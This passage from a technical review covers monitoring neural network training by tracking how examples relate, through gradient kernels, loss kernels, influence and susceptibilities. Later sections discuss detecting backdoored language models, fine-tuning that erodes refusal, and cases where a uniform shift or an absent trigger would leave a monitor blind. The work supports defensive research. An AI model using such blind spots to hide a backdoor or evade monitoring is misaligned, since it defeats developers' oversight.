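| Kernel | [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]] | [[1.5, 0], [0, 1.5]] |
| Training on both: fall in loss per unit of time | 3 | 3 |
| Training on both: fall in each error | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Training on the first only: fall in each error | 1 and 0.5 | 1.5 and 0 |

In the coupled case, each error falls by 1 because of its own example and by 0.5 because of the other. In the uncoupled case, each error falls by the same total amount, but entirely because of its own example. The overall loss curve is therefore the same in both cases at that moment, and so are separate loss curves for the two examples. If the developer trained on the first example alone, the answer to the second would change only in the coupled case.

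The loss curve gives some information about the kernel over time. If the errors were 1 and −1, the loss would fall at a rate of 1 in the coupled case and 3 in the uncoupled one. But each slope is only one number, while a kernel for 750 examples has 281,625 distinct entries.

### Very wide networks and real ones

Jacot and colleagues proved that, in the limit of infinitely wide layers, a network's kernel stays constant during training if the weights are scaled in a particular way. Roughly, so many weights contribute to each output that each weight needs to change only a little, which hardly affects the gradients. With K constant, the equation dr/dt = −K r has an exact solution. An eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors that K multiplies by a single number λ, its eigenvalue, and the pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt). In the coupled example, the pattern (1, 1) has eigenvalue 1.5 and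 the pattern (1, −1) has eigenvalue 0.5. Training therefore reduces the error common to both examples at three times the rate of the error that distinguishes them.

If the kernel K stayed fixed while real networks trained, tracking changes in it would be useless for monitoring. A network with a suitable fixed kernel can fit any labels for its training examples, including those of a backdoor, so harmful training would leave K unchanged.

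Real networks depart from the theory because they have limited width and developers train them with large learning rates. A survey, *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), adds that the kernel stays constant only under the special scaling. With standard scaling, the kernel keeps changing even at infinite width and after correcting for its overall size. *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) uses the common name "rich regime" for training in which the kernel changes substantially.

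Fine-tuning may fit the theory better than training from scratch does. *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK*, a post about an early version of Lin's paper, mentions a 2022 finding that the kernel of a pretrained language model predicted how well fine-tuning would work on some tasks. Where this holds, the kernel might change little during fine-tuning. A developer might then learn more from the starting kernel than from how it changes. The starting kernel shows which answers a new training example would affect.

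### How the kernel changes during training

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked the kernel through 200 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Their kernel distance is 1 minus the cosine between two kernels, or 1 minus uncentered CKA. The kernel's velocity is the distance between two nearby checkpoints divided by the time between them. In the main network, a ResNet20, the velocity was high for the first two or three epochs, then settled at a low value above zero.

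They also tested how useful the kernel was at different points in training. They trained the network normally up to some epoch, then switched to a simplified form of training that kept the kernel fixed. If they fixed the kernel after three or four epochs, the final error was at most a third of what the initial kernel gave. A kernel from epochs 30 to 90 did about as well as full training.

The sharp division into two phases depends partly on the scale of the graph's axes. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) plotted the kernel's performance against training time on log-log axes and found that it improved at a roughly constant rate through most of training. Anyone monitoring training should therefore expect the kernel to drift even late in a healthy run. Like CKA, kernel distance is poor at detecting rare events.

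Other early work examined what the kernel was changing towards. Baratin, George and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, found that a few eigenvalues quickly outgrew the rest. They measured this with the effective rank, which is roughly the number of eigenvectors that matter. They divided each eigenvalue by the total, calculated the entropy of these shares, and raised e to that power. The uncoupled kernel above has an effective rank of 2, and the coupled one has 1.75. In a VGG19 network trained on CIFAR-10, the effective rank fell below 10% of its initial value early in training, and the kernel's CKA with a table built from the labels rose.

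Baratin and colleagues' experiments with random labels are the most relevant to monitoring. When many of the training labels were random, the effective rank on training examples fell while test accuracy rose. The rank then rose again as the network began to memorize the random labels and test accuracy dropped. A developer could have noticed this harmful change without a test set. In another experiment, they added 1,000 difficult images, either digits with random labels or Japanese characters, to 10,000 ordinary handwritten digits. The kernel aligned with the labels faster and more strongly on the ordinary digits. A single kernel computed over all the images would have hidden this difference, but the researchers could separate the two groups only because they had created them.

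The kernel can change before the loss does. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, call this silent alignment. They scored how well the kernel K matches the list of desired outputs y as yᵀKy / (‖K‖ |y|²), where ‖K‖ is the same norm as in CKA. For y = (1, 1), the coupled kernel scores 0.95 and the uncoupled one 0.71. When they trained a two-layer network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the score rose and levelled off by about time 50, in the paper's units, while the loss did not start to fall until about time 300.

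This happens because the initial weights are very small. The outputs are then close to zero, and the loss can hardly fall until the weights grow, but the weights can already turn towards the directions required for the task. The effect also depends on whitened data, meaning inputs transformed to vary equally in every direction. With unwhitened images, alignment continued to change while the loss was falling. Fine-tuning starts from weights that are already large, so this analysis gives no reason to expect an equally early warning there.

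### Eigenvectors as features

An eigenvector of the kernel assigns one number to each example, so a researcher can compare it with any attribute of the examples. Lin tested whether the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues match features that a model is known to use.

Lin first trained a small network with 512 hidden neurons to add two numbers from 0 to 28 and give the remainder after division by 29. Such a network memorizes its training examples and then, after a delay, suddenly starts to answer new ones correctly, which researchers call grokking. Researchers also know that it finds the answers by representing the inputs as sine and cosine waves and combining these into waves for the sum and the difference.

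The kernel's eigenvalues formed two blocks of 56, each followed by a sharp drop. Each block was the right size for two families of 28 waves. Lin scored the overlap between a block and a family from 0 to 28. The first block scored 27.54 for waves of the separate inputs, and the second scored 26.53 for waves of the sum and difference. Random directions scored about 1.8.

The first block was present before any training, because it comes from how the network receives its inputs. A match between an eigenvector and a feature therefore does not show that the model has learned the feature. The second block's match with the waves for the sum was weak at first and rose smoothly during training. It rose fastest around the onset of grokking, when the network already got every training example right. This change was visible in the kernel but not in training accuracy, though Lin had to know the waves to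 measure the match.

The same approach worked on a one-layer transformer, which learns only a few waves. Which ones it learns depends on the random seed. In the run Lin reports, the best-matching groups of eigenvectors for the different layers scored between 3.86 and 3.97 out of 4, against at most 0.16 for random directions. The post also covers a network that has to store more features than it has neurons. Drops in that network's eigenvalues marked both the number of features it could reconstruct and the total number of features.

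Lin's last test used a real language model, though a small one, Gemma-3-270M. The examples were 1,024 excerpts from simple children's stories, and the features were 14 grammatical properties of the next word that the model predicted. For each property, Lin chose the best of the top 25 eigenvectors from each layer on half of the excerpts and tested it on the other half. As a comparison, Lin did the same with principal components of the activations:

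| Property of the next word | AUROC, gradient kernel | AUROC, activations |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitive verb | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Noun | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Third person | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Plural | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Determiner ("the", "this") | 0.76 | 0.72 |

The gradient kernel did better on 13 of the 14 properties, by about 0.03 on average across all 14. This is one of the few direct comparisons between gradients and activations, but it covers harmless features in a finished model, and Lin notes that the results are correlational. Nobody has shown that changing the model along one of these eigenvectors would change its behaviour. Lin suggests that the method could eventually show when a model acquires a particular feature during training.

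### Length, layers and cost

The dot product of two gradients is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026) points out that a high dot product can therefore come from a long gradient or from a close match in direction. For example, a gradient of length 1 has a dot product of 1 with a gradient of length 10 if the cosine is 0.1. Its dot product with another gradient of length 1 is only 0.9 if the cosine is 0.9, although that gradient is much closer to it in direction.

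Long loss gradients tend to come from examples that the model gets wrong. Pruthi and colleagues found that misclassified training examples had strong scores with many different test examples, so they removed the misclassified ones to find clearer patterns. The common remedy is to compare gradients by their cosine alone. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) found that the cosine gave more coherent lists of influential images than influence functions, an older method that also takes the curvature of the loss into account. But the cosine discards the gradient lengths, which exposed the wrong labels in the TracIn experiment, so a monitor should record the lengths separately.

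The equations above assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) therefore includes gradients adjusted for Adam, alongside raw gradients and gradients scaled to length 1.

Researchers often save computation by using only some of the layers. Pruthi and colleagues used the last layer for most of their larger models, but Baratin and colleagues found relatively low alignment with the labels in the top layers and higher alignment in several intermediate ones. If all the layers' kernels are added together, the largest can dominate the sum, as happened in Lin's transformer, where they differed in size by orders of magnitude. *Influcoder* (2026) uses only the gradients of low-rank adapters and leaves out the vocabulary embeddings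 and the output layer, which it describes as noisy.

Ordinary training computes one average gradient per batch, whereas a kernel needs a separate gradient for each example. Lin calculates that J would take up 40,000 GB for 1,000 examples, 100 million weights and 100 outputs. Random projection saves space by multiplying each gradient by a random matrix, which gives a much shorter list of numbers and roughly preserves dot products. Pruthi and colleagues used lists of 1,472 numbers for a large image model. At that length, J in Lin's example would take up about 0.6 GB. The projection typically adds an error of about 0.03 to a cosine, so weaker similarities cannot be distinguished from noise. Lin used the Lanczos method to avoid storing J or K. It finds the top eigenvectors by repeatedly multiplying the kernel by a vector.

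The number of gradients grows linearly with the number of examples, but the number of pairs grows quadratically. A kernel for 10,000 examples has about 50 million distinct entries, compared with 281,625 for 750. Multiple outputs make the full table larger, because it has a row and a column for each combination of example and output. Baratin and colleagues used only 100 images at a time, but with ten classes their table had 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns.

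Developers also have to decide which checkpoints to measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that TracIn may lose accuracy because it uses only selected checkpoints. Pruthi and colleagues recommend choosing them from periods when the loss is falling steadily, since loss gradients are tiny once the loss has levelled off. This is reasonable for explaining what a model has learned, but monitoring also has to detect harmful changes after that point. Output gradients are better suited to this because they don't necessarily shrink as the error does.

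## Comparing examples by how their losses move together

A small change in a network's weights raises the loss on some examples and lowers it on others. If many random changes move the losses on two examples together, the model probably depends on the same weights for both. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, used this idea to build a similarity matrix. Unlike loss gradients, the matrix remains informative once the model fits the examples well, because moving the weights away from a good setting raises the losses again.

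### The loss kernel

Let ℓ(z; w) be the loss on example z when the network has weights w. The entry of the loss kernel for examples z and z′ is

K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)]

To get this covariance, one samples many weight settings near the trained weights w*, multiplies the two losses' deviations from their own averages at each setting, and averages the products. The normalized version divides by the spread of each loss:

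R(z, z′) = K(z, z′) / √(K(z, z) K(z′, z′))

R is the ordinary correlation, between −1 and 1. Suppose the cow and camel classifier, after it has learned to rely on the background, has these losses at four nearby weight settings (the numbers are invented):

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Camel on grass | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
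| Cow on sand | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Camel on sand | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Settings 2 and 4 weaken the model's link between grass and "cow", which raises the loss on the cow on grass and lowers the loss on the camel on grass. Those two losses have a correlation of −1, while the losses on the two cows have a correlation of 0. A strong negative correlation is also evidence that two examples depend on the same weights. Adam and colleagues convert R into a distance, 1 − R, which would put the two grass photographs as far apart as possible, even though their activations are very similar.

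For small weight changes, K(z, z′) is approximately ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ Σ ∇ℓ(z′), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the sampled weights. In this approximation, the loss kernel compares the two examples' loss gradients, giving more weight to the directions in which the sampled weights vary most.

### Which weights to sample

Many weight settings give a network exactly the same outputs. Some neurons, called ReLUs, output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Doubling such a neuron's bias and incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights changes no output. It does change the gradients, which halve for the incoming weights and double for the outgoing ones, so a measurement at a single setting partly reflects an arbitrary choice. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics due to Sumio Watanabe, deals with models of this kind by studying the whole set of settings with low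 loss. Adam and colleagues sample from the part of that set near the trained model:

p(w) ∝ exp(−βL(w)) · exp(−γ‖w − w*‖²/2)

L(w) is the total training loss. The first factor makes weight settings with a high loss unlikely, and the second keeps the samples close to w*, because the aim is to study one trained model rather than every model that fits the data. The constants β and γ set the strengths of the first and second factors, respectively. The kernel still depends somewhat on the arbitrary scale of the weights, because the second factor penalizes a change of a given size equally in every weight, and doubling a neuron's incoming weights alters what counts as a small change.

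Nobody can draw from this distribution directly for a large network. The researchers approximate it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which repeats the step

w ← w − (ε/2)[βg + γ(w − w*)] + √ε ξ

Here ε is a step size, g is an estimate of the gradient of L from a small batch, and ξ is random noise. Each step is an ordinary training step with added noise and a pull back towards w*. The researchers run several such chains from w*, discard the early steps, and record the loss of every probe example at each later step. They don't have to compute a gradient for each probe example, so they avoid the enormous table of gradients that a gradient kernel requires.

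### Two arithmetic tasks and a thousand image classes

Adam and colleagues first tested the kernel on a two-layer transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97. If the two tasks depend on entirely separate weights, p(w) splits into two independent parts and the covariance between an addition and a division is zero. They computed the kernel for 10,000 inputs, half from each task. Covariances between tasks lay in a narrow band around zero, and those within a task were much larger. They also used UMAP, a program that draws points on a low-dimensional map while trying to keep near neighbours together. The map had one cluster for each task and a small extra one for divisions of zero, whose answer is always zero.

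The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.931 for telling the tasks apart, but this figure comes from the average rise in each example's loss under sampling, projected onto a single direction, and does not measure the clustering. The test was fairly easy because the two tasks used different vocabularies, so each had its own embedding weights even if they shared the rest of the network. The researchers could not confirm that the rest of the network used separate mechanisms for the two tasks.

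The second test used Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For 10,000 photographs, the nearest neighbours under the kernel often shared a texture, shape, colour or type of object. Even with same-label pairs left out, neighbours were more likely than chance to belong to related categories in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy.

Adam and colleagues then drew maps for several checkpoints of a training run. At the start, the maps showed almost no structure. By step 710 they roughly separated animals from things, and by step 1,388 dogs formed a cluster. Many smaller groups were distinct by step 3,290, and the arrangement had settled by step 5,298. Other researchers found the same broad-to-fine order with activations, but the evidence here is a series of pictures, without a score for each checkpoint.

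Leaving out same-label pairs was necessary because noise in the final layer's weights moves the losses of all images that share a label together. Ten sampling steps on an untrained network were enough to recover every label. A monitor that found high correlations within each class could therefore be measuring the labels instead of anything the model had learned.

In one experiment, the researchers gave 1,000 ImageNet photographs wrong labels and trained the network until it had memorized them. The mislabelled photographs formed their own cluster on the map. Their losses also varied more under sampling, with an average variance of 2.138 against 1.112 for the other photographs. Using this variance to detect the mislabelled photographs gave an AUROC of 0.958. But the variances are the diagonal of the kernel, so, like self-influence in TracIn, they involve no comparison between examples.

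### Influence as a negative covariance

Researchers who want to know how a training example affects a model can use the same covariance with its sign reversed. Suppose that βᵢ is the weight of example i in the total loss. Raising βᵢ makes settings with a high loss on example i less likely. If the loss on example j tends to be high at those same settings, its expected value falls. The rate of change is

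BIF(i, j) = ∂E[ℓⱼ]/∂βᵢ = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ)

This is the Bayesian influence function. A negative value means giving example i more weight helps the model with example j, and a positive value means it hurts. Classical influence functions require inverting the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives, which is impossible when the loss is flat in some directions. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Bayesian version to a single trained model and reports that it scales to billions of parameters.

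### Why influence can peak or change sign

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, predicted that one example's influence on another can change abruptly during training. They treat training as Bayesian updating, in which a learner revises a probability distribution over weight settings as data arrive. After n examples, the distribution concentrates in the region of weight space with the lowest value of about nL + λ log n. Here L is the average loss in the region, and λ measures the solution's complexity, roughly the number of directions in weight space that the data constrain. If a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one but a λ that is 5 higher, the distribution shifts to the complex solution after about 4,170 examples. Near the switch, the distribution covers both regions, which Lee and colleagues call phases.

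The law of total covariance splits the covariance of two losses into the average covariance within each phase and the covariance of the phase averages. Let the phases have probabilities π and 1 − π, and let Δᵢ be the difference between the average losses on example i in the two phases. The average loss in the first phase then differs from the overall average by (1 − π)Δᵢ, and the one in the second phase by −πΔᵢ. Multiplying the deviations for examples i and j and averaging over the phases gives

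between-phase covariance = π(1 − π)ΔᵢΔⱼ

With loss differences of 0.4 and 0.6, this is 0.06 when the phases are equally likely and 0.0216 when the odds are 90 to 10. If the covariance within each phase is −0.03, the influence changes sign twice:

| Odds of the two phases | Within phases | Between phases | Total covariance | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 0 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.03 | 0.03 (harmful) |
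| 90 to 10 | −0.03 | 0.0216 | −0.0084 | 0.0084 (harmful) |
| 50 to 50 | −0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 | −0.03 (helpful) |
| 10 to 90 | −0.03 | 0.0216 | −0.0084 | 0.0084 (harmful) |
| 0 to 100 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.03 | 0.03 (harmful) |

The covariance within the new phase may also differ from that within the old one, in which case the sign can change permanently. The peaks should be largest for the examples whose losses differ most between the phases, so a peak would also show which examples a transition affects.

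This prediction is for a distribution that covers both phases, but the sampler starts from one checkpoint and γ keeps it nearby. If the sampler never reaches the other phase, the measured covariance leaves out the between-phase term.

### A toy hierarchy and small language models

Lee and colleagues tested the prediction on a two-layer linear network that learned the features of eight living things. Such a network first learns to distinguish animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. The dog example helped with the sparrow while the network was learning what animals have in common, but hurt once the network had to separate mammals from birds. Influence peaked when the network's internal representations of the different groups split.

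They checked this by retraining without the dog. Over a whole run, the losses on the other examples changed in much the same pattern as the measured influence. However, they chose the sampler settings that best matched the retraining, so the agreement looks better than it would have if they had fixed the settings beforehand. In a separate check, they removed the dog for only 100 epochs, starting at different times. This hurt the model's performance on the cat most around epoch 3,000 and helped it most around epoch 6,000, which is when the dog's measured influence on the cat had its negative and positive peaks.

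These results are good evidence that influence depends on timing, but weaker evidence that phases explain why. The researchers also derived the influence curves from this network's gradient descent equations, without a mixture of phases, and a classical influence function corrected for flat directions showed a similar trend.

In language models, tokens were grouped by their role in the text, such as opening brackets, closing brackets and ends of words. One group, induction tokens, contained tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the text, such as "cat" when "the cat" appears a second time. In Pythia models, the average correlation between losses on induction tokens began to strengthen around step 128 and peaked around step 30,000, which fits earlier findings about when these models learn induction. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training and later hurt each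 other.

The public checkpoints were too far apart to show the transition in detail, so the researchers trained their own 14-million-parameter Pythia model and saved it every 100 steps. They measured it on random sequences whose second half repeated the first. The correlation between repeated tokens from different sequences rose suddenly as the model learned to copy, but correlations involving unrepeated tokens did not. A standard score had begun to show copying in the attention heads responsible for it just before the correlation rose, so the loss correlations would have given no earlier warning to a developer who already knew what to look for.

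The last experiment altered the training of a 3-million-parameter model by giving induction tokens four times their normal weight for 500 steps at a time. Doing this within the first 1,500 steps delayed the skill or prevented the model from learning it stably. Doing it at steps 4,000 to 4,500 or 5,000 to 5,500, when the influence between induction tokens was rapidly becoming more negative, sped up learning. The same data can therefore have opposite effects at different times, and measured influence was a useful guide to which effect to expect. However, the skill was harmless, and the comparison used a single initialization.

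### Susceptibilities and the embryology of a small model

A susceptibility relates an example to one part of the network, such as an attention head, instead of to another example. It is the negative covariance between how much changing only that part's weights raises the overall loss and how much the loss on one token differs from the overall loss. If it is negative, changes to the head that hurt the model in general also tend to hurt its prediction of that token, which suggests that the head supports the prediction. A positive value suggests that the head works against it. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) shows that influence and susceptibility are the same kind of covariance, taken between different quantities.

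Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, used susceptibilities to follow a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads through training. They took 260,000 tokens in context and described each by its 16 susceptibilities, one for each head. Tokens with similar susceptibilities depend on the heads in similar ways, so comparing them gives a relational signal. They used UMAP to map the tokens at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900, and compared the results to the development of an embryo.

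The map was long and thin from the start, with different types of token thoroughly mixed. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, while the model's induction heads were forming, the map thickened as induction tokens moved to one side. The share of these tokens' variance along the second main direction rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. The researchers also found a "spacing fin" they had not been looking for, made up of space characters arranged by how many spaces came before them. This suggests that the model counts spaces, though nobody has worked out how.

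Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on three more models with different initial weights and data order. In all four models, the same types of token occupied the same regions, the induction tokens separated from the rest, and a spacing fin appeared, although different heads were responsible. The fin broke away from the main body and later rejoined it in only two of the four. The shared features could give a monitor a picture of normal development to compare a new run against. But four runs, judged largely by eye, are far too few to estimate how often a healthy run would look abnormal.

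Two-dimensional maps can also suggest structure that is not there. UMAP distorts long distances and tends to space points evenly even when the data are uneven. Wang and colleagues therefore redrew their maps with neighbourhoods ranging from 15 points to the equivalent of 8,000, and ignored any structure that did not appear in every map. They also confirmed the fin by averaging the susceptibilities directly. The maps still make small effects look large. A single direction, close to the average susceptibility over all heads, accounted for 95% of the variance at the end of training. The fin was not visible in the three main directions, and each of the other directions held less than 0.4% of the variance. A monitor should compute its alarms from the full matrix and use the map only for inspection.

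Later work has extended these methods. *Patterning* (2026) uses susceptibilities to choose which tokens to reweight in order to change how the induction circuit forms. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) finds clusters of tokens in a 14-million-parameter Pythia model and evidence of the same clusters in larger models. It notes, however, that nobody has demonstrated susceptibility analysis on the largest models in use.

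### Sampler settings, cost and the Bayesian ideal

The choice of γ can change which examples look alike. In Inception-v1, a low γ grouped photographs by colour, whereas a high γ grouped them by category. Kernels computed with γ between 900 and 1,500 agreed closely, so the choice matters less in that range. A developer who changed γ between checkpoints could still mistake the effect for a reorganization of the model.

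Researchers have no standard way to choose the settings. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) relies mainly on plots of the loss during sampling. The loss should rise above its starting value and then level off. The paper looks for one group of settings that works at every checkpoint. That may be difficult because early in training, when the model is still far from a minimum, the sampler's gradient steps can continue training the model and make many losses fall together.

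In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found a more serious problem in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer came from the neighbourhood of the trained model. When they made the pull back towards w* strong enough to preserve the predictions, only the pull and the noise had any effect. In that case Σ is the same in every direction, and the loss kernel is approximately an ordinary table of loss-gradient products that takes much more compute to produce.

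Ji and colleagues avoided the problem by changing one component at a time and keeping only changes that preserved the predictions. They then compared the steepness of the loss around each component with how much removing the component altered the model's output. Over 154 checkpoints, changes in these two measures had a median correlation of 0.51. The correlation was almost the same, 0.50, when they replaced each component's removal effect with the typical effect across the whole model, so most of the agreement came from a trend that all the components shared. A shared trend may also explain why other curves rise and fall together during training.

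*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) avoids some of these difficulties. At each checkpoint, it compares the original and rewritten versions of a response using the same sampled weights, then tracks how the difference between them changes over training. A monitor could do the same with suspicious examples and matched harmless ones.

Computing the ImageNet kernel took three hours on four A100 graphics processors. Adam and colleagues describe this as a one-time computation, but a monitor would repeat it at every checkpoint, which would take 1,200 processor-hours for 100 checkpoints. Using fewer samples makes the kernel noisier. Lee and colleagues used 800 samples per checkpoint for their Pythia measurements. If those samples were independent, two unrelated losses would typically show a correlation of about 0.035 in either direction by chance. Successive samples from a chain are not independent,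 so chance correlations are probably larger. For language models, the sampler yields a loss for every token without extra computation.

The loss kernel measures how losses respond to weight changes around a checkpoint, however the model got there, so it does not assume that training is Bayesian. Interpreting a peak as a phase transition does require that assumption, and Lee and colleagues name the gap between Bayesian learning and actual training as the main weakness in their theory. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) narrows the gap slightly by showing that noisy gradient steps drift towards the more degenerate solutions that a Bayesian learner prefers, but its proofs require a kind of smoothness that networks with ReLUs lack.

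### A test on backdoored inputs

The studies of development above involve ordinary skills. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) tested whether loss correlations also reveal harmful behaviour. They score an input by the average correlation between its loss and the losses of trusted examples, and treat a low score as suspicious. They don't know the correct output for a new input, so they compute its loss against the model's own answer. In the cow and camel example, this would label both grass photographs "cow" and change their correlation from −1 to roughly 1.

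A hidden backdoor should use directions in which the weights can change without affecting normal behaviour, because otherwise ordinary tests would expose it. The backdoor's loss should therefore move independently of the trusted losses. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to answer with abuse when a trigger appeared. After 1,024 training examples, their score had an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.834 for the best of four activation-based detectors. In a model trained to disguise the trigger in its activations, the AUROCs were 1.000 and 0.910.

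Image models were harder to defend when less of the training data was poisoned. A defence's score rises when it blocks the attack and falls when it reduces accuracy, and doing nothing scores 0.5. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the best version that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, and the best rival averaged 0.83. With 0.1% poisoned, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59. These scores use the most favourable threshold for each set of inputs, which a defender would not know in advance.

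The trusted examples don't have to contain the trigger, but the method can flag a backdoor only when a triggered input arrives. The researchers scored inputs separately at each of three checkpoints and did not test whether changes in the kernel between checkpoints would reveal the backdoor without such an input.

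## Why similarity between examples might reveal more than weights or loss

Activations, gradients and losses can each give a developer a similarity matrix at every checkpoint. The argument for monitoring that matrix, in addition to the weights and the average loss, has four premises:

1. A harmful change alters which examples the model treats alike.
2. The alteration affects examples in the probe set.
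3. It stands out from the changes that ordinary training causes.
4. The weights and the loss do not show it as well.

A monitor works only if all four conditions hold. If each held in 80% of harmful runs, independently of the others, all four would hold in 41% of them.

### Harmful changes with and without a change in similarity

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three guard models, which screen requests to other AI systems, on 2,000 ordinary instructions and answers. One of them, Granite Guardian, refused 85% of harmful requests before the fine-tuning and none afterwards. The CKA between its old and new activations was 0. This fits the first premise, but the change was obvious without a monitor because the model's answers had become incoherent. The zero is also odd, because with only 64 examples standard CKA usually gives even unrelated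 activations a high score. Either the activations had stopped varying between prompts or the calculation failed.

The second guard model, WildGuard, is a counterexample. Its refusals fell from 35% to 5% after fine-tuning, but its activations separated harmful from harmless requests slightly better than before. The distance between the two groups' averages, divided by their spread, rose from 0.97 to 1.01. Hossain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had disrupted how the model turns its activations into a decision. They tested refusal on only 20 requests, so the number refused fell from seven to one.

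Results for chat models also conflict. *Q-realign* (2026) found that fine-tuning reduced the separation between harmless and malicious requests. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that training on ten harmful examples shifted the activation directions involved in refusal, and that this shift grew as more attacks succeeded. But in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a linear classifier fitted to the original model's activations still separated harmless from malicious requests in damaged versions of Llama, with an AUROC of at least 0.892.

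Part of the disagreement may come from where in the prompt researchers measure. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data, such as general instructions and maths problems, to produce 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. The researchers fitted linear classifiers to each original model at two positions, the last token of the request and the last token of the chat template (the fixed text after the request that prompts the model to start answering). They then applied the classifiers unchanged to that model's fine-tuned versions.

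At the end of the request, every fine-tuned model kept 97% to 113% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. At the end of the template, the models with weakened refusal kept a median of 38%, compared with 87% for the others. Models whose compliance had risen more kept less separation (rank correlation −0.87). Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones, which had not moved, and the requests that a model now complied with had moved furthest. This is the kind of change the first premise describes, but a developer who recorded activations a few tokens earlier would have missed it. Cao and colleagues measured separation along one direction, so the change might be less clear in a table of all pairwise similarities.

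A change that affects every example equally is harder to detect. Suppose a model refuses a request when some number in its activations exceeds 0.5. Two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.8, and two harmless ones score 0.2 and 0.1. Fine-tuning then subtracts 0.5 from every score. The model now complies with all four requests, but the difference between any two scores is the same as before. Centering removes the shift, so CKA between the original and fine-tuned models is exactly 1.

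Some real fine-tuning comes close to a uniform shift in activations. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks such as always choosing the riskier of two options. The model could then report that it was risk-seeking. They recorded what a low-rank adapter added to the activations at 40 tokens, half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar, and nearly all the additions lay along a single line. On most of the tasks, training one fixed vector and adding it to the activations worked as well as the adapter. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) also describes recovering fine-tuned behaviour with a single vector. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), fixed vectors improved mathematical performance about as much as full fine-tuning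 for nearly all combinations of model and dataset, so a uniform shift can change a model's behaviour considerably.

A fixed vector leaves similarities unchanged only at the layer where it is added. Later layers are not linear and may respond differently to different examples. Wang and colleagues trained a vector that they added to the last token of every prompt, yet it made the model choose risky options only when a trigger was present. Their preliminary explanation is that the vector changes which earlier tokens the last token draws information from. If so, prompts with and without the trigger would separate in later layers. A developer can also track a shift shared by all examples by recording the average activation over the probe set, although that average doesn't measure how examples relate to one another. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*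 (2026), Nghiem, Ho and colleagues recorded it along seven directions for traits such as honesty.

### Choosing the probe set

If a backdoor leaves the model's handling of every probe example unchanged, the similarity matrix will be the same before and after the model learns it. No way of analyzing the matrix can then reveal the backdoor, so a probe set without the trigger may show nothing. There are three main sources of probe examples:

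| Source | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Poisoned examples, if the sample includes any | Has few examples that break a shortcut, and the model may memorize it |
| Held-out ordinary data | Side effects of a harmful change on normal inputs | Normally lacks triggers and unusual cases |
| Deliberately chosen contrasts | A change in one particular distinction | The developer must think of the distinction beforehand |

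Of these sources, only training data is likely to contain an unknown trigger, but a random sample may miss it. A random probe set of 750 examples would have a 0.12% chance of containing a poisoned one if poisoned examples were as rare in the dataset as in the largest model's pretraining text in the study by Souly and colleagues. If 1% of a fine-tuning set were poisoned, a probe set of the same size would contain seven or eight poisoned examples on average. Training data is less useful for detecting shortcuts. In the cow and camel example, nearly every training photograph fits the shortcut, so a sample would contain few cows on sand.

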